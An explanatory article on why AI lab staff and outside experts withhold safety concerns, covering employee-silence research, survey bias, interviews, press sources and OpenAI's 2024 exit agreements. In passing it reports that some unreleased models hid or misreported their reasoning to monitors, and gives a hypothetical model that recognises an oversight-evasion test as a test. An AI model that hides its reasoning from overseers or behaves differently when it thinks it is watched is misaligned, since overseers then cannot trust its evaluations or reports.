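# The reasons AI lab staff and outside experts give for withholding safety concerns

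## What it means to withhold a safety concern

Some people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it is dangerous but do not say so in public, or say less than they believe. Their concerns range from a flaw in a single safety test to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many work, or used to work, at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are academics or policy specialists. Organisational researchers have studied similar behaviour in ordinary workplaces for decades under the name "employee silence", and much of the vocabulary for describing withheld safety concerns comes from their work.

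People withhold a safety concern when they have one but do not state it, or state a weaker one, to an audience that could use it. For example, someone might privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five but tell a committee of lawmakers only that AI carries risks worth taking seriously. The statement is true, but the committee will probably infer a much lower chance than the speaker's estimate. A researcher who has looked at the evidence and is not worried is not withholding a concern, but their silence looks the same from outside, which is a large part of why the subject is hard to study.

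Understatement is hard to prove in a real case. *AI titans' biggest private fear* (Axios, 2026) reports that the people building AI voice their fears in private and, "in more careful ways, publicly". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, with figures of 10%, 20% or more. Such odds were already familiar in the field, but a speaker may leave out a number because it is a guess and would sound like a measurement. A reasonable test for understatement is whether the audience would act differently if it heard the private version.

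### Internal voice and public disclosure

A person can share a safety concern with one audience and withhold it from another. Internal voice means raising a concern with colleagues, managers or a company reporting channel, while public disclosure means stating it to the press, the public or lawmakers. Many people do the first without the second. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was now "public-facing", according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times carried. By this account, the employee had been raising the concern with colleagues, but the public had not been hearing it.

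Some insiders defend keeping concerns inside the company on principle. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn regulators, board members and the public. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected in a post quoted by TIME that safety work inside the company needs people who trust one another to keep confidences. On this view, it is right to raise a concern only internally, provided that managers listen.

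Speaking up and staying silent at work are only weakly related. The meta-analysis *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* found an average correlation of −0.15 between them, whereas true opposites would have a correlation near −1. An employee who often speaks up may also often hold back, on other matters or in front of other people. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which workers at AI companies kept safety concerns out of meetings for fear of damaging their reputations.

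### Insiders and outside experts

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of a frontier lab. An outside expert is an academic, policy specialist or independent researcher who has relevant knowledge and does not work for one. What separates them is mostly access. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal tests. Some of these models, they said, hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to the people monitoring them. They also described arguments over whether to train new models at all. An academic who studies only released products could not learn this. (These sources did speak to the press, without their names. That counts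 as public disclosure, though a reader has little means of weighing who is talking.)

Outside experts have other advantages. An employee of one lab sees little of what its rivals keep unpublished, and may know nothing about how regulators handle drug trials or nuclear power. An outsider with that regulatory knowledge can judge whether a company's safety argument would pass in those fields. Outside researchers can also pool opinion across many institutions. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios reported, 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. They estimated a 12% chance that, even with efforts at mitigation, dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Researchers can form such a view without access to company secrets. Lawmakers might therefore get an outside expert's withheld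 judgement from someone else, while an insider may be the only person who can give them a particular fact.

### Types of silence

Organisational researchers first studied silence as a property of whole firms. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces it to managers. Many managers fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and some also hold unspoken beliefs that employees look after their own interests, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers stop asking for opinions and react badly when they get them. Employees then talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

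Employees can sincerely fear speaking up and still overestimate the danger. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues connect the two events and spread the story, and soon everyone believes that the company punishes critics.

A shared climate does not explain why one person in it keeps quiet, and for that the motive matters. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, distinguished three motives. Acquiescent silence comes from the belief that speaking would change nothing. People keep defensive silence to protect themselves from harm, and prosocial silence to benefit others or a cause. Knoll and van Dick (2013), in *Do I Hear the Whistle…?*, added opportunistic silence, which serves the silent person's own advantage, for instance by guarding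 useful knowledge or avoiding extra work. (They call the fear-based type quiescent; it is the same thing as defensive silence.)

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier lab helps test whether a new model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. The model passes, but the engineer notices that in several transcripts the model writes that the situation looks like a test. The engineer begins to doubt that the result would hold in real use. At the launch review, the chair asks for any concerns about the results, and the engineer says nothing.

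The silence is defensive if the engineer keeps quiet because the chair also decides on promotions and is known to hate delays. It is acquiescent if the engineer raised two such doubts last year, watched both launches go ahead on schedule, and now sees no point in speaking up. It is prosocial if the engineer wants to spare the colleague who designed the test and would take the blame. It is also prosocial if the engineer thinks the managers will put up with only one serious objection a year and is saving it for a more dangerous model due in the spring. It is opportunistic if the engineer expects that whoever reports the flaw will have to spend three weeks rebuilding the test, and wants to avoid the work.

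The launch goes ahead whatever the engineer's reason for withholding a concern, but the remedy depends on the reason. An anonymous reporting channel might well help an engineer who is afraid to speak up, but not one who stays silent because they think speaking up would change nothing.

The four types don't fully cover two variations of this case. In the first, the engineer is six weeks into the job and says nothing, assuming that somebody senior has already thought of the problem. None of the types covers this kind of self-doubt well. In the second, the engineer speaks, but says only that a few transcripts could use another look. This milder statement could come from any of the same motives, because the types describe why people hold back, not how much.

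Observers can usually see that someone is silent but not why. Van Dyne and colleagues proposed that people misread the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech, because silence gives fewer clues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and left the company the following year. In June 2024 TIME noted that Sutskever had not commented publicly on these events and that the reasons for his departure were unknown. Outsiders could not tell whether fear, a contract, loyalty or the absence of any concern explained his silence.

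### Silence in ordinary workplaces

People in ordinary jobs also withhold concerns. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries, recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The topics they avoided were mostly mundane, such as a colleague's incompetence or a badly run process, though a fifth mentioned ethics or fairness.

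The interviewers then sorted the reasons, and each person could give several. The last column below matches the reasons to the types of silence. This match is approximate and was not made by Milliken and colleagues.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 employees | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Own lack of experience or tenure | 32.5% | none |
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | defensive |
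| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 30% | none |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | defensive |
| Speaking would make no difference | 25% | acquiescent |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | defensive |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% | prosocial |
| Poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% | none |

The ranking deserves little weight. With 40 respondents, 30% is twelve people and 27.5% is eleven, so each of the five fears and beliefs is only one person ahead of the next. The respondents were also fairly young, were recalling past events, and had volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up to superiors. Milliken and colleagues thought that any wish to look good would have led respondents to underreport their silence.

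When respondents described their fears, they mentioned losing a job or a promotion less often than becoming known as a complainer. They expected that reputation to lose them trust, then cooperation, and eventually the ability to do their work. Someone who keeps quiet for this reason is protecting both a career and the standing that would make a later objection count. Defensive silence and silence meant to preserve influence are therefore less distinct than the definitions suggest.

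*International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021), a much larger survey, found a different order. It asked 8,222 employees in 33 countries how often they had kept silent for each type of reason, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). Prosocial reasons averaged 3.60 and acquiescent reasons 3.53, ahead of fear-based reasons at 3.21 and opportunistic reasons at 2.58. *The Bridge*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, also mentions some evidence that apathy is more common than fear. The opportunistic score may be low partly because people are reluctant to admit that they hid a problem to save themselves work.

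The motives also often occur together. Knoll and colleagues found within-country correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 between the types of silence, so an employee who often keeps quiet out of fear also tends to do so out of resignation. Asking employees for a single reason will miss this overlap.

These figures apply only partly to AI. The prosocial items in the survey concern colleagues' feelings, embarrassment and trouble, and none covers silence for the good of a cause, the kind that matters most among people worried about AI. The 33 countries did not include the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Milliken and colleagues studied what employees keep from their bosses, whereas the Anthropic employees in the group chat had to worry about a different audience.

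### The questions in order

A person deciding whether to state a concern in public faces roughly five questions, and a discouraging answer to any one can stop them from speaking up.

1. Do I know of a danger? Someone who has never met the arguments, or has met them and disagrees, stops here and withholds nothing.
2. May I speak? William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees, told TIME in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements at AI labs made it risky to talk about their concerns.
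3. What will it cost? Saunders had also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, and thought that the interview itself might forfeit shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI had by then said that it would not enforce the term.
4. Will it help? The engineer whose earlier warnings changed nothing gives up at this point.
5. Will others join? A lone critic is easier to dismiss than twenty.

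The order of these questions helps in interpreting what people report, although people do not work through them in sequence, and Saunders spoke despite bad answers to the second and third. Someone deterred by a contract may never have asked whether speaking would help, so an interviewer who hears "I signed something" should not infer that the person would otherwise have spoken.

Feeling safe and expecting to have an impact also seem to affect different behaviour. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* found that the belief that speaking has an impact was more strongly associated with how much people spoke up, while the feeling of safety was more strongly associated with how much they held back. If that pattern holds at AI labs, legal protection alone might lead fewer people to withhold concerns without producing many more warnings.

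Whether others will join depends partly on what each person believes the others think. Of the 34 employees in the interview study who had kept quiet, 26 said co-workers knew of the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it. In the opposite situation, called pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. The group chat at Anthropic should have made that mistake difficult, at least for the people in it.

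## How the reasons are collected and how far they can be trusted

Withholding a safety concern leaves no record, so almost everything known about why people at frontier labs keep quiet comes from people describing themselves or their colleagues. These accounts come from anonymous surveys, confidential interviews, unnamed remarks to journalists, statements made after leaving a lab, and openly published arguments. Some of the disagreement between their results arises because these methods reach different people.

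### Anonymous surveys

Of these methods, only an anonymous survey could give a proportion, such as the share of staff who have withheld a concern out of fear, but it would need replies from a large and fairly representative part of the workforce. Outsiders rarely have a lab's staff list to sample from, so they mostly have to advertise the survey and rely on whoever responds.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, is running such a survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may answer. The questions cover awareness of concerns that someone could raise, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. The core questionnaire takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI has promised a report but has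 not published any results.

To protect respondents, AIWI runs the survey on LimeSurvey and says it records no IP addresses, which could identify a device or an office network, and sets no cookies. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers. It also asks people on a work device or network to switch to a private one, which may be the most useful precaution, since an employer can often see what its laptops connect to.

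The more anonymous a survey is, the harder it is to know whether a respondent works at a lab. AIWI uses four checks. It recruits through entry points that give a first indication of where people work, and it monitors how they fill in and navigate the form. It also asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer, and afterwards it removes sets of answers that contradict one another. These checks should keep out casual outsiders, but they would do less to stop a former employee with a grudge or a current one who answers twice.

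AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" on the same page where it says it monitors metadata on survey completion. Perhaps it means only that it keeps nothing that could identify a person. But nervous employees, whose answers the survey most needs, might want that spelled out.

The surveyors have a stake in the subject. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI as lobbying technology companies, in public and behind closed doors, to be open about their whistleblowing systems. A finding that staff face high barriers would help AIWI's campaign. Coventry's ethics board approved the questions, but AIWI lists a Coventry scholar among the campaign's coalition partners, so the university is a less independent check than it might seem. The wording of the questions will deserve close scrutiny when the report appears, but the report will still be worth considering because few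 neutral bodies are trying to survey these staff.

Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, surveyed AI workers, and Mousicos reported the results in October 2026. Of those who answered, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When Movchan asked why, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity or vesting, the gradual process of gaining ownership of their shares.

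The 82% figure measures whether people spoke up internally, not whether they went public. It includes a respondent who kept quiet in a meeting but emailed a manager an hour later, and one who later talked to a reporter. The question also covers much more than safety. For example, an engineer who said nothing when a colleague overstated a chatbot's accuracy would truthfully answer yes.

The wording also builds in a motive, because only people who found speaking "professionally risky" should have said yes. Someone who kept quiet because nobody ever listens should not be counted in the 82%, so it is unsurprising that the leading reasons were fears. The two percentages also don't show how many people named at least one of these fears. That share could be anywhere from 42%, if the same people named both, to 82%, if no one named both.

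How well the results apply to frontier labs depends on how many people answered and where Movchan found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to insurance websites. In the same survey, 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capability work, which might reflect a worried industry or might mean that worried people were more willing to answer. A marketing agency also has an incentive to publish striking numbers. The survey is some evidence that people in AI jobs often keep concerns to themselves at work, but much weaker evidence about the staff of any particular lab.

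Surveys that recruit online may now also be collecting answers from chatbots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study by Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, which concluded that this is not yet happening on any significant scale. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist whose own paper on the danger had drawn wide attention, was unconvinced, pointing out that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. The study also used participants whom Prolific already considered reliable, so a survey with an open link could get more chatbot responses even if the study is right about its own participants.

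### Who answers

Selection bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not in what the survey is meant to measure. An extreme example is *research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that invites junior AI safety researchers to fill in a four-minute questionnaire. The post says beforehand that silence in the field is probably a "significant information bottleneck". A reader who has withheld an objection in front of a famous researcher will recognise the description and is more likely to respond than one who never has.

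The bias can also run the other way. The most frightened employees may not trust a survey link, whatever assurances come with it, so a survey about fear could miss the people who feel it most. Because both biases can occur at once, it is often impossible to tell whether a result is too high or too low.

It is possible to work out how wrong the result could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees, that 100 of them answer a survey, and that 82 of those say they have withheld a concern. Nobody knows anything about the other 900. If none of them has withheld a concern, the true share is 82 in 1,000, or 8.2%. If all of them have, it is 982 in 1,000, or 98.2%. In general, when a fraction r of people respond and a fraction y of those say yes, the true share lies between

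r × y and r × y + (1 − r).

The width of the range is 1 − r, the fraction who did not answer, so a bigger survey with the same response rate does not narrow it. At a lab of 10,000 with 1,000 replies, the usual margin of error, which covers only chance variation in a random sample, would shrink from about 7.5 percentage points to about 2.4, but the range would still be 8.2% to 98.2%. Even a response rate of 50% would leave a range from 41% to 91%.

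The extremes are unrealistic, since it would be odd if none of 900 people had ever withheld a concern. But mild assumptions also change the result a lot. If the people who did not answer were half as likely as the others to have withheld a concern, the true share would be about 45%, and a headline with the word "most" would be false.

### What people say they would do

Some surveys cover what people expect to do instead of what they have done. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) replied (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). One question was what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. A quarter said they would speak out publicly, to the media or online, and 31%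 said they would resign or threaten to.

Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI, picked at random, so only about 350 of the 524 would have been asked this question. Those who opposed the work then chose the actions they would take. Among opponents, 42% would resign or threaten to, compared with 31% of everyone asked. This implies that roughly three in four were opposed and that about a third of opponents would speak out. Less than 1% of opponents said they would do nothing.

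Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 17% responded, so by the arithmetic above, the share of all 3,030 who would have said they would speak out could be anywhere between 4% and 87%. Because Zhang and colleagues knew whom they had contacted, they could check for bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents, which a survey shared through an open link does not allow. Respondents were more likely to work in academia, and their work was less widely cited. Industry researchers, whose silence matters most for frontier labs, were therefore under-represented.

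Saying in a questionnaire that one would speak up also carries no risk. The scenario is unusually clear, with a single decision that most respondents already thought wrong. A safety concern at a lab is more often a disputed forecast, and the person who holds it may be unsure whether the evidence is bad enough to act on. Most of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had at some point failed to raise an important concern with a boss. They were recalling any issue over a whole career, so this does not contradict a figure of less than 1% for one dramatic case. It does suggest that the 25% is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

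The same caution applies to a possible baseline from the general workforce. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a third of more than 1,000 Americans said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. It is tempting to set that beside Movchan's 82% and conclude that AI workers are far more afraid. But the Americans were predicting how they would respond to wrongdoing, while the AI workers were remembering whether they had ever kept quiet about a much wider range of problems. (Outten & Golden is a law firm with a whistleblower practice, so it too has an interest in the answer.)

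### Asking without asking

People may lie in an anonymous survey if they doubt that it is anonymous. A list experiment avoids this problem by never asking the sensitive question directly. The researcher splits respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I changed teams last year", and reports how many are true, without saying which. The second sees the same four plus a fifth: "I have kept a safety concern from my managers because I feared for my job." Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average counts should come from the fifth statement.

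Suppose that each group has 400 people. The first reports an average of 1.80 true statements, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 0.9. The second reports an average of 2.15, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The difference is 0.35, so the estimate is that 35% of people have withheld a concern out of fear. These numbers are invented too. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one random sample to another, is

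√(1.0²/400 + 0.9²/400) ≈ 0.067.

The 95% confidence interval covers about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 22% to 48%. If the researcher had asked all 800 people directly and got the same 35%, the standard error would be only 0.017. The extra privacy makes it four times as large. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researcher would need sixteen times as many respondents to match the precision of direct questioning. For a safety team of 40 people, split into two groups of 20, the standard error would be about 0.30, which is too large for the result to be of any use.

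The method also assumes that people count honestly and that adding the fifth statement does not change how they count the other four. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the fifth statement is true of them, so the designer should pick four harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. A list experiment does not correct for selection bias, because an employee who refuses to open the survey is in neither group.

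### Confidential interviews

Interviews can uncover unwritten reasoning. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field because many of their opinions "are not written down anywhere", and found more disagreement with standard views about AI risk than expected. Interviews also allow follow-up questions that a tick-box survey doesn't. If an employee says that raising a concern would do no good, the interviewer can ask what happened last time.

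Gladstone AI carried out the largest early exercise of this kind involving frontier labs, for a report on AI risk that it wrote for the US State Department. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (March 2024) describes how the company spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published excerpts without naming the employees or their labs. One employee worried that their lab could not contain a human-level AI, although the lab thought it might build one soon. Another described a lax approach to safety that came from a wish not to slow down.

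Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and a co-author of its report, told TIME that many of the lab employees who spoke to Gladstone were weighing how likely they were to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. This is useful evidence that the reason exists, but it doesn't show how common it was, because Harris gave no count and the 200 experts included an unstated number of lab employees. Harris also called the project a clearing house for researchers who were "not convinced" that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe, so contented employees had less reason to come forward. The account is also indirect, since an employee explained the reason to Gladstone, Harris summarised what many employees had said, and a journalist chose what to print.

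Academic interviewers usually describe their methods more fully, which makes the limits easier to see. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of them working at commercial AI labs, about how companies involve the public in developing AI. The topic is far less sensitive than a safety concern, yet three of the 12 did not allow any quotation. The researchers found participants through their professional networks and through recommendations from earlier interviewees. This is often the only practical way to reach people inside a closed company, but people tend to recommend others who think as they do, so ten interviews on a subject like catastrophic risk might come from a single circle of friends.

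### Unnamed sources in the press

A journalist who grants anonymity usually knows who the source is, and can ask for documents or look for another witness. This makes a false identity less likely than in an open survey.

The November 2026 Axios report by Mills on Anthropic and OpenAI drew on more than two dozen sources. Some said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety. That is a large number of sources for a news story, and a single disgruntled employee is unlikely to have invented the dispute. But the number does not show what proportion of staff held these views. The sources included people outside the companies, and several may have been repeating an account of the same meeting.

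Mills also printed on-the-record replies from the companies, which surveys and confidential interviews normally don't include. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These replies let readers compare the two sides, though neither shows that the employees were wrong.

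The report is weaker evidence about silence, because it shows that people hold these concerns but not why they keep them from the public. The sources' wish to stay anonymous suggests that they expected some harm from being named, but that could equally have been a lawsuit, a lost job or a friend's anger. Some of the worry was also public. Mills quotes a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead said development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

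### People who have left

Former employees can speak under their own names and describe what they saw. Readers can check where these employees worked and consider what they might gain from speaking. Their evidence is best when it is about themselves, such as why they said nothing for two years and what changed.

They are less reliable on what other people privately think. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, said on resigning that many in the industry privately fear AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported this, and also that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Turner's job there was to think about how to prevent that. People in such jobs spend their days with colleagues who take the danger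 seriously, and might well overestimate how many others do.

Part of the claim has better support. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, said publicly while still working there that he and other researchers believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this within a decade at above 10%. His statement is also a counterexample to the idea that staff cannot speak until they leave.

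Testimony is weakest where an employee and a company disagree about a motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Koch founded AIWI, and the article argues for stronger legal protection. The timing is suggestive, but an outsider can't settle the matter from the two accounts.

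The main problem with testimony is that it comes only from people who spoke, and collecting many cases does not solve it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and records dozens of features of each. This is a sensible way to learn how whistleblowing unfolds, but learning what prevents it would also require data on people who stayed silent. Suppose 20 of the 30 whistleblowers had enough savings to live on for a year. Money would look decisive only if a smaller share of their silent colleagues had such savings, and nobody has compiled a list of those colleagues.

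### Arguments in the open

Some people argue publicly about whether insiders should speak. Achiam defended confidentiality at OpenAI, while Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls for staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and go public. Wiblin argues that companies respond to such pressure partly because they fear employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make talented people harder to hire and keep.

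An advantage of an open argument is that anyone can challenge its premises. Wiblin's argument depends on a factual claim about what companies fear, so a critic could look for cases in which staff protested and nothing changed. But a good argument for silence is not evidence that anyone is silent because of it, since people often find the best justification for their behaviour long after they have settled into it.

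The case for silence is probably also underrepresented in public debate, because its supporters can't make it as openly as people who favour speaking out can make theirs. For example, a policy adviser who understates their fears to stay credible with lawmakers can hardly say so in a published essay that those lawmakers might read.

### Comparing reasons across methods

Most people asked why they kept quiet will favor the explanation that reflects best on them, and may sincerely believe it. Saying they wanted to retain influence sounds responsible, and saying they feared a vindictive employer puts the blame on someone else. Admitting that the pay was good is less comfortable. The employees who told Gladstone that they wanted to keep their influence may have judged their situation correctly, but someone who simply wished to keep the job might say the same thing.

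Anonymity should make people less inclined to give flattering reasons, which is one reason to take seriously the 40% who cited lost equity in Movchan's survey, despite the survey's other faults. Respondents had little to gain by inventing a financial motive. Similarly, an embarrassing reason that someone gives under their own name deserves more weight than a noble one.

The numbers themselves are harder to compare than they look. In a question that says "choose all that apply", respondents read a list and tick whatever seems true. Recognising a reason is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so ticks are plentiful, and a reason that the designer left off the list scores close to zero. In an interview, people mention what comes to mind, and the researcher later sorts their remarks into themes. A theme that 30% of interviewees raised unprompted may matter to more people than an option that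 42% ticked. (When Responsible AI UK sorted researchers' written concerns about AI by topic, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, malicious use headed the table with only 10.6%.)

The ranking of interview themes also depends on how finely the researcher divides them. Groves and colleagues began with 71 codes, or labels for transcript passages, and merged and revised them into 56. They deliberately set no threshold for how often a code had to occur. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, three separate fears were given by 30%, 27.5% and 22.5% of employees. A single "fear" category would cover between 30% and 80% of employees, depending on how many gave more than one. Fear could therefore rank level with inexperience or far above it in the same interviews.

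Comparisons are more reliable when the same questionnaire goes to different groups, or to the same group twice. They are more reliable still when something changes that should affect whether people speak. For example, if employees blame a contract for their silence and the company then releases them from it, those it was really stopping should start to talk. It would be worth going back to any who stay quiet to ask why.

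## Confidentiality agreements, company shares and gaps in the law

In May 2024, OpenAI said it was releasing former employees from agreements not to criticise the company. Some then started to talk, but they still had a separate duty of confidentiality. Nobody knows how many of the others had anything critical to say.

### How a contract keeps someone quiet

A new employee at a frontier lab normally signs a confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA). It covers non-public information learned on the job, such as test results, model designs and launch dates. It does not usually cover opinions that anyone could form from public facts. A researcher could therefore tell a newspaper that AI might cause a catastrophe, but not that the lab's model failed a particular test last week.

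People disagree about how restrictive confidentiality agreements are in practice. In 2024, simeon_c started a discussion on the online forum LessWrong by proposing a reward for Daniel Kokotajlo. One participant had signed three of OpenAI's agreements, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them reasonable because they leave people free to discuss anything they learned elsewhere. Another had met many people who found the legal boundaries so unclear that they shared almost nothing about the company. Both could be right, since the agreements for visitors are probably much narrower than those for staff.

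Confidentiality can also make an opinion less persuasive, even when someone is free to state it. An unpublished result may lead an employee to expect dangerous AI sooner. The employee may be able to share the new forecast but not the reason for it, and an unexplained forecast is easy to dismiss.

A non-disparagement agreement adds a ban on criticism. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that OpenAI's version would have stopped former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of public information. A former employee who read in a newspaper that OpenAI had cut a safety team could not have called that a mistake. Because praise was still allowed, the public would have heard only from former employees who approved of the company, and might have taken the others' silence for contentment.

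People who are leaving have little reason to make such a promise, so a company usually offers them something in return, such as extra severance pay. OpenAI instead used shares that the employees had already earned. Staff at technology start-ups often receive most of their expected pay in shares that vest over several years, and they tend to regard vested shares as theirs. If they can lose those shares by refusing to sign, refusing becomes very expensive. If they can also lose them by breaking the agreement later, every critical remark puts the shares at risk for as long as the agreement lasts.

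### The OpenAI exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's agreement with former employees. Piper wrote that it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Five days later Vox published a second report, based on leaked documents. In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested shares. In two cases the documents expired after only seven days. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to review them. When another employee asked for two more weeks, the company replied that not signing could affect their equity and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take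 back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Most of the former employees gave in and signed.

When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his shares and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. These are occasional share sales that a private company arranges. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so staff had few other ways to sell. A former employee excluded from every tender offer would still own the shares but might never be able to sell them.

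Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, also refused. He resigned in April 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it created artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By these figures, the family would have had at most about $350,000 left without it.

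Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future, but refusing to sign removed only one of several things that might keep him quiet. He was not yet sure what he wanted to say, was "a bit scared of media attention", and was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

OpenAI reversed its policy in stages. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision on cancelling equity and said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known it was there. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published incorporation documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. They allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and to decide who could sell in tender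 offers. Altman's signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision, though it does not prove that he had read those clauses.

After the documents came out, OpenAI went further and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, would never cancel vested equity, and was releasing former employees from the old clauses unless the non-disparagement promise had been mutual. It did not promise to let former employees who criticized the company sell their shares. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which does not address whether criticism could affect their ability to sell. If OpenAI really had never taken back anyone's shares, the threat alone was enough to make most people sign.

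### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared on 4 June, less than two weeks after the reversal. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

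The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
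4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

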